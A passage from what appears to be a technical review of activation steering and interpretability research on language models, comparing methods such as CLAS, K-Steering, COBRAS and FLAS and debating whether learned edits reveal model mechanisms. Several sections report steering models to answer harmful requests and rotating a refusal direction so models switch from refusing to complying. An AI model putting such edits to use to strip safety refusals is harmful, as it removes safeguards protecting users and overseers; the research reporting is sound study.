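The comparison with LoRA and ReFT is less even because CLAS had the labelled prompts as well as the ten examples, while they had only the examples. One task also lowered the LoRA and ReFT averages by about six to eight points. In that task, the training answers for harmful requests contained only the opening of a reply, and LoRA and ReFT scored 2% or less. CLAS scored 65% to 88%, using a direction taken from the difference between harmful and harmless prompts.

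With more examples, most of the advantage disappeared. These are the averages over the four models:

| Training examples per task | CLAS | LoRA, rank 1 | ReFT, rank 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 79.3 | 68.8 | 68.3 |
| 100 | 82.7 | 85.0 | 82.3 |
| 450 | 83.9 | 81.2 | 82.4 |

LoRA's drop between 100 and 450 examples suggests that its settings did not suit the larger set, so CLAS's small lead in the last row is weak evidence that CLAS is better. Hsu and colleagues tried ranks 4 and 8 only with ten examples, and the higher ranks gave no consistent improvement. Higher ranks usually need more data, and the experiments don't show how they would perform with 450 examples. CLAS is therefore a good choice when examples are scarce, but the results don't show that freezing the direction helps when examples are plentiful.

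Freezing it limited the damage to other tasks. Hsu and colleagues steered the models towards answering harmful requests, then tested them on all eleven tasks with the proper instructions in the prompt. The average score fell by 45 to 67 points with LoRA and by 1 to 19 with CLAS. A fixed strength did less damage than CLAS on two of the four models and more on the other two. When the target was refusing toxic requests, a fixed strength did less damage on three of the four, including the 70-billion-parameter model, where the average fell by 8 points with a fixed strength and by 30 with CLAS.

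### Steering with a random direction

If the strength accounts for so much of the effect, the direction may matter less than researchers usually assume. Hsu and colleagues tested this by replacing v in each layer with either a random vector or a vector that changes only the first entry of the hidden state, which amounts to steering one neuron per layer. The table shows scores averaged over all tasks and models.

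| Direction | Fixed strength | Computed strength |
|---|---|---|
| From the probe | 66.2 | 79.3 |
| Random | 28.8 | 61.9 |
| One neuron | 25.0 | 61.4 |

When the strength was computed for each token, arbitrary directions performed nearly as well as good directions with a fixed strength. They were competitive with the probe's directions on six tasks, including arithmetic, C++ and translation, but failed on elaborate vocabulary and first-person summaries.

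Random directions also had almost no effect in Li and colleagues' 2023 experiments, which used a fixed strength. When the strength is trained, successful steering is weaker evidence that the model uses the direction for that behaviour, because a trained strength can probably produce the behaviour along an unrelated direction by combining many small pushes at well-chosen tokens and layers.

### Different strengths within one answer

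In another test, the model had to return three fields in JSON, a structured text format: two edited versions of a document and an exact copy. Hsu and colleagues used one sentiment vector per layer to try to make the first version negative and the second positive without changing the copy. CLAS learned from ten examples to apply the vector with opposite signs in the two edited fields. The copies typically had a similarity to the original above 0.98 out of 1. The method also worked for simple versus complex vocabulary and for wordy versus short versions.

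A fixed strength cannot do this because it pushes every field the same way. Fixed strengths large enough to change the sentiment also often broke the JSON format. PSR's ReLU would also rule out opposite signs along one vector. But the researchers did not test LoRA or ReFT on this task, and nothing in ReFT's formula prevents it from doing the same.

### Which directions can detect a concept?

When v comes from a probe, the same direction can also be used to monitor the model. Hsu and colleagues projected the last token's state in each prompt onto a single direction and fitted a threshold to decide whether the prompt contained the concept. Averaged over layers and tasks, the probe's directions classified 93% to 97% of prompts correctly, depending on the model. LoRA's directions reached 70% to 74%, ReFT's 68% to 74%, and random ones 66% to 68%. Random directions probably beat the 50% expected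 from guessing because prompts with and without the concept followed different templates.

The probe was built to detect these concepts, so its success is unsurprising. The comparison also used only the directions that LoRA and ReFT *write* to. Both methods have a second vector that reads the input and sets the strength, which is the more natural place to look for a detector. The result still shows that a direction can steer well without being a good detector. AxBench found the reverse for the difference in means.

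### Combining several gates

Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, used CLAS to control two things at once, such as answering in German and reasoning step by step. Each attribute has a fixed difference-in-means direction and its own learned strength, and the edit adds the two results:

h + s₁(h)v₁ + s₂(h)v₂.

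Strengths trained separately may be wrong when both edits are active, because each edit changes the states that the other reads in later layers. Joint training avoids this by starting from the separate strengths and training them together with both edits active. In a sequential variant, only the second strength adapts. The table gives average scores out of 100 for 126 pairs of language and behaviour on nine models. The scores combine success at producing the attributes with the relevance of the answer.

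| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Constant strengths | 49.6 |
| Strengths trained separately | 64.8 |
| Prompting | 72.4 |
| Strengths trained one after the other | 78.3 |
| Strengths trained jointly | 82.5 |

All the steering methods use the same directions, so the 33-point range comes from the strengths alone. Computing the strengths from h accounts for 15 points, and training them together accounts for almost 18. Tuning constant strengths for both attributes together might also give some of the second gain, but Gurgurov and colleagues tuned them only for each attribute separately.

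After joint training, a strength depends on more than how much of its attribute is missing. On Llama-3.1-8B, the strengths in a combination had the same sign at 71% of layers and tokens before joint training and at 39% afterwards. They were also more often large at the same time after joint training. The gates seem to have learned to offset each other's unwanted effects, so every combination needs a new training run.

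For single attributes, computed strengths averaged 84.1 and constants 74.8, but constants did better in some cases, such as informal style, where they scored 48.1 and computed strengths 15.4. Gurgurov and colleagues had to add a penalty that keeps each strength near the best constant, because the gates could otherwise shrink to almost nothing. Without the penalty, computed strengths averaged 75.3 on Llama-3.2-3B, practically the same as the 75.2 for constants. On Llama-3.1-8B, they still led clearly, at 81.9 to 69.6.

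Computed strengths also lowered test scores less than constant strengths did. On four tests of knowledge and reasoning, two Llama models averaged 70.7% without steering, 63.9% with a jointly trained pair of edits that used computed strengths, and 41.6% with a pair that used constant strengths.

### Choosing only the moment

CLAS and PSR control both when to edit and how strongly. In *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) isolated timing by fixing the direction and strength of the edits and limiting the share of tokens that a method could edit. On two models, they compared rules for choosing which tokens to edit, with edits meant to reduce toxicity or add fear or sadness.

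Their simpler rule, CFP, projects each state onto the target direction and edits the tokens that have the lowest values. The other, CLABS, also takes recent tokens into account. It measures how far each token falls short of a target value, keeps a running average of these shortfalls, and edits the token with probability

p₀ + shortfall + 0.2 × running average,

limited to between 0 and 1. The constant p₀ keeps spending within the budget. The average gives the newest token a weight of 0.2, so it covers roughly the last five tokens. If a single token falls short by 0.5 after a stretch with no shortfall, the two terms after p₀ add 0.52 to the probability. If five tokens in a row fall short by 0.5, they add 0.57 at the fifth. The current token clearly dominates.

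Each edit also changes the states that CLABS reads next, so the rule could overcorrect and oscillate. Eshraghi and colleagues proved that it settles for a range of settings if the projection responds linearly to steering, which is a simplification of how a real model behaves.

With the smallest budgets, both rules changed the text two to three times as much as choosing tokens at random or choosing those where the model was least certain of the next word. The differences shrank as the budget grew, since there was less left to choose. For the two emotions, editing about half the tokens with CLABS achieved 89% to 92% of the effect of editing all of them. CLABS also preserved fluency better than random timing. In a test on ordinary instructions with half the tokens edited, perplexity was 23.9 with CLABS and 30.2 with random timing, compared with 23.0 for the unedited model and 41.2 when every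 token was edited.

To measure how much memory helps, Eshraghi and colleagues removed parts of CLABS while keeping the budget at one half. The toxicity score fell by 0.12 with random timing, 0.15 with the running average alone, 0.21 with the current token alone, and 0.24 with both the running average and the current token. The current token's hidden state, the only input that PSR and CLAS use, was therefore enough for three quarters of the improvement over random timing.

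## Nonlinear maps and multi-step flows, 2025–2026

PSR and CLAS compute how far to move each token's hidden state, but within a layer they always move it along the same direction. This works only if moving along that direction leads to a suitable state from wherever the hidden state starts.

### When one direction is not enough

Suppose hidden states have two entries. Texts with the wanted behaviour have states in two groups, at (3,4) and (3,−4), and texts without it have states at (0,1) and (0,−1). The averages are (3,0) and (0,0), so the difference in means is (3,0). Adding this vector moves (0,1) to (3,1), which is far from both groups. Scaling the vector doesn't help, because the second entry stays at 1.

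The right change is (3,3) for the state (0,1) and (3,−3) for (0,−1). An affine map can produce both changes by adding 3 to the first entry and multiplying the second by 4, but it would send a new state, (0,0.2), to (3,0.8), which is again between the groups. Only a nonlinear map can send every state close to the nearer group.

*Kernelized Activation Steering* (Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar picture to explain how a difference in means can fail. If the two sets of texts have the same average hidden state, the steering vector is zero and has no effect, however much the sets differ otherwise.

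*IDEEA* found such groups in the outputs of attention heads. In Llama-2 7B, activations for truthful answers formed several clusters, which might correspond to confident statements, careful hedges and refusals. A fixed vector can push a chat model into whichever cluster is easiest to reach. "I have no comment" counts as truthful on TruthfulQA, but not as informative. Li and colleagues' fixed truthfulness vectors raised the share of uninformative answers from 37% to 45%, while choosing a direction for each input lowered it to 15%.

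### Choosing among a few directions

IDEEA is the simplest way to vary the direction. For each selected attention head, it groups the wanted activations into two to six clusters and the unwanted activations into the same number. It then pairs each unwanted cluster with a different wanted one, choosing the pairing whose directions are most alike.

In the two-group example, pairing (0,1) with (3,4) and (0,−1) with (3,−4) gives the directions (3,3) and (3,−3), whose cosine similarity is 0. The opposite pairing gives (3,−5) and (3,5), whose cosine similarity is −0.47, so IDEEA uses the first pairing.

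IDEEA edits each activation using the stored direction best aligned with it. On TruthfulQA, this raised the product of truthfulness and informativeness by an average of 34.2% across six models, compared with 17.4% for the best competing method, a fixed linear map called SEA. IDEEA's lead depends on Gemma-2 2B, where the score rose from 0.279 to 0.572. Without that model, the average gains are about 20% for IDEEA and 21% for SEA.

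IDEEA performed worse when it had more freedom in choosing directions. Letting it combine any unwanted cluster with any wanted one, instead of using the fixed pairs, lowered the score by 0.033 on average. Letting the number of clusters vary between heads lowered it by another 0.041.

### Following a classifier's gradient

A classifier can provide a direction for every state instead of a short list. The gradient of its score is the direction in which the score rises fastest, and if the classifier is nonlinear, this direction differs between states. Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, use this in a method called K-Steering. It changes a hidden state h to

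h − α∇L(h),

where L is the classifier's average score for the behaviours to avoid minus its average score for the behaviours to produce, and α sets the step size. The classifier is a network with two hidden layers of 256 units. PPLM also followed a gradient, but had to compute it through the whole language model. K-Steering only needs to go through the small classifier.

Suppose the classifier's score for the wanted behaviour is h₁ + |h₂|, which a ReLU network can compute because |h₂| = ReLU(h₂) + ReLU(−h₂). The score rises fastest along (1,1) when h₂ is positive and along (1,−1) when h₂ is negative. With α = 3, K-Steering moves (0,1) to (3,4) and (0,−1) to (3,−4). It also moves (0,0.2) to (3,3.2), close to the upper group, which the affine map failed to do.

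K-Steering can also repeat the step, computing a new gradient each time. The scores of a ReLU network are piecewise linear, like |h₂|, so the gradient changes only when the state crosses into another piece. Oozeer and colleagues found that several small steps improved steering, but several large ones could ruin the text.

They tested K-Steering on six conversational tones and ten debating styles, steering three models toward up to three of these at once. It beat an average of several difference-in-means vectors in every setting. But the main measure was a second classifier of the same design that read the model's final layer, which may favour a method that works by raising a classifier's score. As a check, a language model judged the 15 comparisons in which this classifier found the largest differences, and agreed with it in only 10. *ORBIT* (2026) also points out that K-Steering's own classifier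 covers a fixed set of attributes, so adding one requires new training.

### Similarity to recorded examples

Kernelized Activation Steering (KAS) follows a gradient without training a classifier. It scores a state by comparing it with recorded activations:

S(h) = average of k(h, y) over wanted examples − average of k(h, y) over unwanted examples.

The kernel k is a formula for the similarity of two states. KAS moves h by a fixed distance in the direction that raises S fastest, usually in a single step.

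If k(h, y) is the dot product h·y, that direction is the difference in means for every h, so ordinary steering is a special case. The default is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−|h − y|² / 2σ²), whose gradient is

k(h, y)(y − h) / σ².

Every wanted example then pulls h towards itself and every unwanted one pushes it away, with closer examples weighted more heavily. In the two-group example with σ = 2, the upper group has about seven times the weight of the lower one for the state (0,1). If σ is very large, all examples have nearly equal weight and the direction becomes the difference in means again.

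The distance is fixed, so only the direction depends on the input, the reverse of CLAS. KAS also has to store the example activations and compare each new state with all of them.

Abdullaev and colleagues tested KAS on multiple-choice questions about six behaviours, such as flattery and a preference for short-term rewards, with a system prompt that discouraged each behaviour. The table gives the average probability of the answer that shows the behaviour and the average score on five general tests, both in percent.

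| Edit | Gemma-2-9B, behaviour | Gemma-2-9B, general | Mistral-7B, behaviour | Mistral-7B, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.8 | 71.7 | 31.7 | 69.7 |
| Difference in means | 80.5 | 59.0 | 66.3 | 58.8 |
| KAS, Gaussian kernel | 82.5 | 58.7 | 70.5 | 62.6 |
| KAS, kernel chosen per behaviour | 83.9 | 56.5 | 81.3 | 62.3 |

The Gaussian kernel improved on the fixed vector by 2 to 4 points. The 15-point gain on Mistral required choosing among five kernels for each behaviour, using 50 validation questions. CHaRS, a cluster-based method, did slightly better than KAS on Gemma (84.4) but no better than the fixed vector on Mistral (65.8). All these edits lowered the general scores by 7 to 15 points. The behaviour scores measure the probability of an answer letter rather than the quality of written text.

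### Rotating instead of adding

Adding a vector usually changes a state's length as well as its direction. States grow longer from layer to layer, so a vector scaled for one layer may be too large or too small for another. Models such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 rescale every state to a standard length before passing it to their attention and feedforward blocks. Vu and Nguyen (2025) conclude in *Angular Steering* that a state's direction matters more than its length, and rotate the rescaled states instead of adding vectors to them.

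The rotation takes place in a fixed plane with two perpendicular axes, b₁ and b₂. The first is a difference in means, and the second captures how that difference varies between layers. If p is the part of h that lies in the plane, the new state is

h − p + |p|(cos θ · b₁ + sin θ · b₂).

The user chooses an angle θ, which sets the direction of p, the part of the hidden state h that lies in the plane. The edit preserves the length of p and the part of h outside the plane. For example, if h = (3,4,12) and the plane contains the first two axes, p has length 5. An angle of 0° gives (5,0,12) and 90° gives (0,5,12), both of which have length 13, like h.

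As with LoReFT's overwriting, states that start at different angles end at the same one. But the map isn't affine, because it doesn't preserve midpoints. With a target angle of 0°, it turns (3,4,12) into (5,0,12) and (−3,−4,−12) into (5,0,−12). The midpoint of the two inputs is zero, which the edit leaves at zero, but the midpoint of the outputs is (5,0,0).

Vu and Nguyen tested the method mainly on refusals. As the rotation angle went through a full circle, models went from refusing to complying and back. Rotating in a random plane had little or no effect on five of six models, unlike the random directions with trained strengths in the CLAS experiments. Rotating the hidden states of every token made two 3-billion-parameter models incoherent at many angles. Rotating only states with a positive component along b₁ kept the text much closer to normal.

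Vu and Nguyen also describe adding a vector and removing a direction as special cases of rotation. This is true once the model has rescaled the result, but the rotation is then in the plane through h and the steering vector, so the plane changes from token to token, while Angular Steering's plane is fixed.

### Paths on a sphere

*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) introduces COBRAS, a method that keeps a state's length but moves it in a direction that depends on the state. COBRAS treats all states at a layer as points on a sphere, which is a reasonable approximation for the four models tested, where lengths typically varied by only 3% to 7%.

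COBRAS first matches unwanted with wanted examples, giving more weight to pairs that are close together while making sure that every example counts equally. It then steers each token in four steps:

1. Average the directions from the current state to the wanted examples, weighted by closeness and by the matching.
2. Subtract the corresponding average for the unwanted examples.
3. Move a short way along the sphere in the resulting direction, and repeat from the new position.
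4. Restore the state's original length.

Moving a unit-length state x by an angle δ towards a perpendicular unit vector u gives cos δ · x + sin δ · u. For example, moving (1, 0) by 30° towards (0, 1) gives (0.87, 0.5), which still has length 1.

The edit moves the state a shorter distance if the state already points towards the wanted examples. A gate also weakens the edit when the prompt is unlike the reference prompts. If the gate starts to close at the 90th percentile of unusualness, a prompt at the 95th percentile is edited at half the normal strength, and one more unusual than every reference prompt isn't edited.

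The table gives scores on TruthfulQA, again truthfulness times informativeness, in percent.

| Edit | Falcon-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.1 | 36.9 | 43.0 | 64.8 |
| Difference in means | 37.9 | 63.2 | 61.0 | 67.7 |
| Linear-AcT | 40.0 | 42.7 | 51.0 | 67.0 |
| COBRAS | 40.3 | 66.4 | 68.1 | 69.7 |

Averaged over the models, the fixed vector achieved about four fifths of COBRAS's improvement. COBRAS had a clearer advantage in reducing toxicity on Mistral, where its toxicity score was 0.096 against the fixed vector's 0.167, but the two were almost equal on Qwen.

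COBRAS also did little damage to general knowledge and arithmetic, but this seems to come from the gate rather than the curved paths. When Dalili and colleagues added a simpler gate to four methods, including the difference in means, all four stayed close to the unedited model's scores on both kinds of test. The gate lowered their TruthfulQA scores by 1.8 to 4.5 points.

Generation with COBRAS took 32% longer. Using a quarter of the examples and only two steps cut the overhead to 7% but lowered the TruthfulQA score by 1.8 points.

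### Changing the coordinates

Nguyen and Le (2026), in *Beyond Linear Activation Steering*, keep the fixed vector but apply it in different coordinates. Their method, INNSteer, trains an invertible network φ, one whose output determines its input exactly, to make the classes of behaviour easier to control with a linear edit. The edited state is

φ⁻¹(φ(h) + αv).

Suppose φ maps (h₁, h₂) to (h₁, h₂ + h₁²), and the edit adds (1,0) in the new coordinates, then applies φ⁻¹. The state (0,0) maps to (0,0), moves to (1,0), and maps back to (1,−1). The state (−1,0) maps to (−1,1), moves to (0,1), and maps back to (0,1). So the same step changes the first state by (1,−1) and the second by (1,1).

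If the map φ were affine, the edit would add the same vector to every hidden state, so the edit depends on the input only because φ is nonlinear. Because φ is invertible, converting the hidden state loses no information, and an edit of strength zero returns the original state. In tests on several model families, *Beyond Linear Activation Steering* found that its edits gave better control than linear, transport-based and other nonlinear edits, with little loss of fluency.

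### Steering as a flow

The repeated steps of K-Steering and COBRAS are examples of a flow, in which a velocity function gives the direction and speed of movement at every state. *ODESteer* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes steering this way, using differential equations. Ordinary vector addition is a single step along the flow, and is exact only if the velocity is constant along the path.

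ODESteer gets its velocity from a barrier function, a tool from control theory that is positive in the region where a system should be and negative outside it. Following the function's gradient moves the state towards that region, and ODESteer recomputes the gradient after each small step. Zhao and colleagues reported a gain of 5.7% on TruthfulQA over earlier methods. In Dalili and colleagues' tests, ODESteer scored 1.5 to 2.0 points above a difference in means on three models, but 5.8 points below it on Falcon-7B.

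These methods all need examples of each behaviour. FLAS, by Jin and colleagues, instead learns one flow for thousands of concepts and takes the wanted concept from a written description, as HyperSteer does. It computes

h_{k+1} = h_k + (T/N) v(h_k, kT/N, c),

where c is the description and v is a trained network that gives the velocity. N is the number of steps, normally three, and the flow time T sets the strength. With T = 2, each step adds two thirds of the current velocity. This way of following a flow is called Euler's method. If v depended only on c, the result would be h + Tv(c), an ordinary steering vector.

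FLAS edits the output of layer 20. Its velocity network resembles one transformer layer and starts from a copy of that layer's weights. At each step it does the following:

1. It adds a vector that represents the current time, kT/N, to the token's state.
2. Cross-attention looks up information in the concept description, which the frozen model's first two layers have already encoded.
3. Self-attention adds information from the states of earlier tokens.
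4. A feedforward part processes the result. The total change made by the network is the velocity.

Jin and colleagues train the network with the next-token loss on about 16,000 concepts, using answers that contain the concept but no counterexamples. They draw T at random between 0.5 and 2 at each training step so that the same network works at different strengths.

They also penalise similar velocities for different concepts, because the network could otherwise settle early on one direction for everything. The penalty averages the last step's velocities over each text, computes the cosine similarity for every pair of texts with different concepts, and adds a tenth of the average similarity to the loss. Without this penalty, fluency at T = 4, twice the longest training time, was about 0.2 instead of 0.85 out of 2.

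### FLAS's scores on AxBench

The table compares AxBench scores. FLAS used T = 2 for every concept, so it had no separate tuning.

| Method | 2B, known concepts | 2B, new concepts | 9B, known concepts | 9B, new concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |
| FLAS | 1.025 | 1.015 | 1.185 | 1.113 |

FLAS clearly beat prompting on the 2B model and scored almost the same on new concepts as on known ones. On the 9B model, its lead of 0.022 on new concepts is only weak evidence that it beats prompting. Another random sample of 100 concepts could change FLAS's 2B average by almost 0.04, and the prompting scores came from an earlier paper that used different test concepts. FLAS scored 0.960 on Qwen3-4B, but Jin and colleagues did not test prompting on that model.

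AxBench does not score accuracy, so a steered model can gain points by adding dubious facts. In one example, the concept was "numerical references" and the question was why city lights hide the stars. FLAS filled its answer with figures such as 181,000 artificial lights and $1,200 in environmental damage, and scored 1.2. The prompted model gave a clear explanation without numbers and scored zero.

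### What the ablations isolate

Jin and colleagues removed or changed parts of FLAS and tested each version on new concepts with the 2B model.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Standard, three steps | 1.015 |
| One step | 0.837 |
| Two steps | 0.970 |
| Ten steps | 1.020 |
| No attention to the concept description | 0.109 |
| No self-attention | 0.969 |
| No feedforward part | 0.955 |
| No diversity penalty | 0.932 |
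| Edit at layer 10 instead of 20 | 1.044 |

The drop to 0.109 is weak evidence about the design of the attention, because without attention the network gets no information about which concept to produce. The one-step result is more informative. It is still above prompting, at 0.762, but 0.178 below the standard version, and most of the improvement comes from the second step.

This improvement may come from extra computation rather than from following a flow. Running the network three times in a row makes it three times as deep, with the same weights each time. Testing a single step through three different blocks would help separate the two explanations, but Jin and colleagues tested additional blocks only with three steps, and the additional blocks made no difference there.

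### The curved paths

In a version with ten steps, the edits followed curved paths. States first moved in a direction shared by all concepts, then turned towards a region specific to each concept. At T = 2 and above, the late steps had cosine similarities above 0.7 with one another and below 0.25 with the early steps. The total changes differed between tokens, with an average similarity of 0.294, compared with 1 for a fixed vector.

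Jin and colleagues conclude that effective steering requires curved, multi-step edits. But the next layer receives only the final state, so a single step to that state would have the same effect. Even an affine velocity can produce a curved path. For example, with the velocity (1, h₁), three steps of size one go from (0,0) through (1,0) and (2,1) to (3,3). Together, these steps form a single affine map, as does any sequence of affine steps.

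The diversity penalty used in training may also have contributed to the bend, because it applies only to the last step and so pushes concepts apart at the end of the path but not at the beginning. Jin and colleagues showed the paths only for models trained with the penalty. The variation between tokens is stronger evidence against a fixed vector, because it concerns the states that the model uses.

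### Nonlinearity, size, data and text

FLAS trains 97.6 million parameters for the 2B model and 255 million for the 9B model. A full-rank affine map for the 2B model, with d = 2,304, would need about 5.3 million, so FLAS's expressiveness does not come from a low-rank edit. Divided among 16,000 concepts, however, the 97.6 million parameters come to about 6,100 each, not much more than the 4,609 in a rank-1 edit. FLAS makes generation 52% slower on the 2B model and 39% slower on the 9B model because it runs the network three times for every token.

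Parameter count alone can't explain the difference in scores. On the 2B model, HyperSteer has about 27 times as many trained parameters as FLAS and was trained on the same collection of concepts, but it scored 0.608 on new concepts, while even the one-step version of FLAS scored 0.837. The main structural difference is that HyperSteer adds the same vector to every token, while FLAS computes a separate change for each. The random flow times and the diversity penalty may also have contributed.

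The number of training concepts mattered at least as much as the form of the edit. Jin and colleagues trained the same nonlinear flow network on 9, 500, 1,900, 5,500 and 16,000 concepts. Its score on new concepts rose with each increase, but it overtook prompting only somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500 training concepts.

Reading the concept from text doesn't require a flow either. The attention adapter that Jafari and colleagues trained on the same collection and a second version of it also beat prompting on unseen concepts. DIAL, which makes a single gated edit per token, scored 1.036 on new concepts with the 9B model, while FLAS scored 1.113, though the test concepts may have differed. *UniSteer* describes another text-conditioned flow, which moves an activation partway back towards a latent state and then regenerates it to fit a new description.

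The tests with smaller datasets show more clearly what nonlinearity adds, because the fixed vector and the nonlinear edit used the same kind of examples and neither read a description. In those tests, the Gaussian kernel gained 2 to 4 points over a difference in means, and COBRAS gained 2 to 7. FLAS has a larger lead on the 2B model, but besides being nonlinear, it uses far more training data and makes a separate change for each token. Jin and colleagues did not include an affine edit for each token, generated from descriptions and trained on the same 16,000 concepts. That comparison would show how much of the lead depends on nonlinearity.

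## Whether learned edits reveal how a model works, 2023–2026

A change in a model's output after a trained edit is not enough to show that the edited direction is part of the model's own mechanism. That conclusion combines three claims, and each needs its own test.

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The edit controls the behaviour | Apply the edit and measure the output |
| The direction encodes the concept | Read h along the direction and predict the concept |
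| The model uses the direction | Change the value along the direction and check that later layers treat it like one of the model's own values |

An edit can pass either of the first two tests and fail the other. In the CLAS experiments, the directions that LoRA and ReFT wrote to could steer the model but were poor detectors. AxBench found that the difference in means was a good detector but steered poorly. A direction can also pass both tests even if the model doesn't use it.

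### A dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with a tiny network that turns a number x into the hidden state (x, 0, x) and computes the output 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The first entry varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero, so only the third passes x to the output.

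The base input 1 gives the state (1,0,1), and the source input 5 gives (5,0,5). Copying the third entry from source to base changes the output to 5, as it should. A swap along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) also changes the output to 5, but leaves the third entry unchanged. It adds 2 to each of the first two entries, which gives the state (3,2,1) and an output of 2 × 2 + 1. The swap uses the difference between source and base in the disconnected first entry to change the dormant second entry.

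Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in a real model, GPT-2 Small, using unfinished sentences about two people. In one, Mary and John go shopping, John hands some milk to someone, and the text stops just before that person's name. The model has to identify which name is repeated and predict the other one. Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on the position of the repeated name, and that the feedforward part of layer 8 contributes little.

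Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find one direction for this position among the feedforward neurons and another in the residual stream. They then swapped states between sentences that differed only in the order of the names. The table shows the percentage by which each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A value above 100 means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

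| What the swap copies | Feedforward neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7 | 140.7 |
| Learned direction, without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 127.5 |
| Whole activation | −8 | 123.6 |

Among the feedforward neurons, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that the layer's output matrix maps to zero. Copying all the neurons made the model slightly more confident in the correct name. The matrix turns 3,072 neuron values into 768 entries, so at least 2,304 independent directions have no effect on the output, which makes such directions easy to find. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random ones.

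They found no direction in the residual stream that all later components ignore. LoReFT and most of the other edits described so far act on the residual stream, which makes them less exposed to this problem.

### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues called the effect an interpretability illusion. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the label. They argued that ordinary hidden states also vary along directions that the next layer ignores, so a good description of them may include such directions.

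They applied the test in the table's second row to the tiny network's third entry, which does carry the signal. The output weights are (0,2,1), and the part of (0,0,1) that lies along them is (0,0.4,0.2). A swap using only this part raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of to 5, so the test would reject the correct direction.

This result depends on leaving the part along the output weights at its reduced length. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling it to length one would make the loss larger, but the output then reaches 5. Their broader criticism still holds for this network. The misleading direction has the same part along the output weights except for its length, so the test accepts both directions after rescaling.

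Wu and colleagues also considered the GPT-2 evidence weak, because the swap among the feedforward neurons changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases. A large percentage change in a small preference may not change which name the model predicts. Makelov and colleagues argued that several components share the signal, so a component is important if it shifts the preference by almost half.

In a second experiment, a swap made GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but each direction was trained on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction may only have learned to produce the source's answer.

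The two groups agree that the model keeps the position of the name in the residual stream, where the learned direction changed 75% of the answers in the first study and about 70% in the reply. The two groups disagree about whether a pathway counts as part of the mechanism if only an intervention activates it. The whole-activation comparison is useful here because it doesn't require splitting the direction into parts. If the feedforward neurons normally passed on the position, copying all their activations should have moved the preference towards the other name.

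### Maps that can match any algorithm

Distributed alignment search usually looks for variables along straight directions. To find variables that a network stores in other ways, researchers can apply an invertible function φ to the hidden state h, swap some entries of the result, and map it back with φ⁻¹. INNSteer uses the same change of coordinates for steering.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if φ can be any invertible function, a perfect match exists between a network and any algorithm for its task. The proof makes five assumptions:

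1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. Different inputs give different hidden states at every layer.
3. Every layer has some hidden state that leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to represent the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

Roughly, the second assumption lets the map φ identify the input from the hidden state, and the third lets it select a state that produces whatever answer the algorithm requires, so φ itself can implement the algorithm.

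Sutter and colleagues tested this on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, using the same kind of name task. The algorithm had one internal variable, for the order in which the names appear. Nonlinear maps matched it almost perfectly to untrained models of every size, although those models could not do the task and so did not meet the fifth assumption. On the largest model, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout training, while linear maps became more accurate roughly as the model improved at the task.

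In a small network trained to compare pairs of inputs, linear maps were less accurate in the third layer, which suggested that the variables were easier to find in earlier layers. With nonlinear maps, the difference disappeared. Accuracy also exceeded 80% on an untrained version of the network. Accuracy for one algorithm stayed near 50% with every map, probably because the trained maps were too small, so a match that exists in theory can be hard to find in practice.

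The more a map can compute by itself, the less its success reveals about the network. A difference in means therefore gives stronger evidence about mechanism than a trained low-rank edit that works equally well, and FLAS's much larger flow network gives weaker evidence still. FLAS's curved trajectories may reflect the flow network as much as the model it edits. This doesn't make expressive edits worse for control. Allowing only linear maps would reduce the evidence problem but miss anything the model stores nonlinearly, which is the dilemma in the paper's title.

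Testing on different kinds of input helps, since the nonlinear maps failed when the training and test sentences used different names. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) connect the problem to an older philosophical debate. Early accounts held that a physical system implements a computation if some mapping links their states, and critics replied that such mappings are too easy to find. Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that the choice of permissible mappings is best studied together with generalisation and prediction. By this standard, the Alpaca price experiment is fairly strong evidence, because the learned subspace also worked for a new price range.

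### Linear maps can connect unrelated concepts

Restricting the map to linear functions doesn't remove the problem entirely. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe a model that correctly chooses "is" or "are" depending on whether the subject is singular or plural. They imagine adding a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so the model's behaviour stays the same.

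Suppose the first entry of a state is −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman", and the second is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. "The man" then has the state (−2,−1) and "the woman" has (2,−1). Copying the component along (0.71, 0.71) from "the woman" into "the man" adds 2 to both entries of "the man" and gives (0,1). The second entry is now plural, so the model writes "are", which makes it look as if a female subject required a plural verb.

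This swap writes to a direction that the model uses all the time, unlike the dormant pathway, so editing the residual stream offers less protection. Distributed alignment search with linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations found such false features in two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. Identifying a feature as false requires showing that the model doesn't normally connect the two directions, and Sutter and colleagues define this independence only informally.

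LoReFT can make the same kind of connection directly, because W can read gender from one direction while R writes number to another. Training on the task loss would reinforce this connection whenever it improved the answers.

### Does steering recreate the model's own states?

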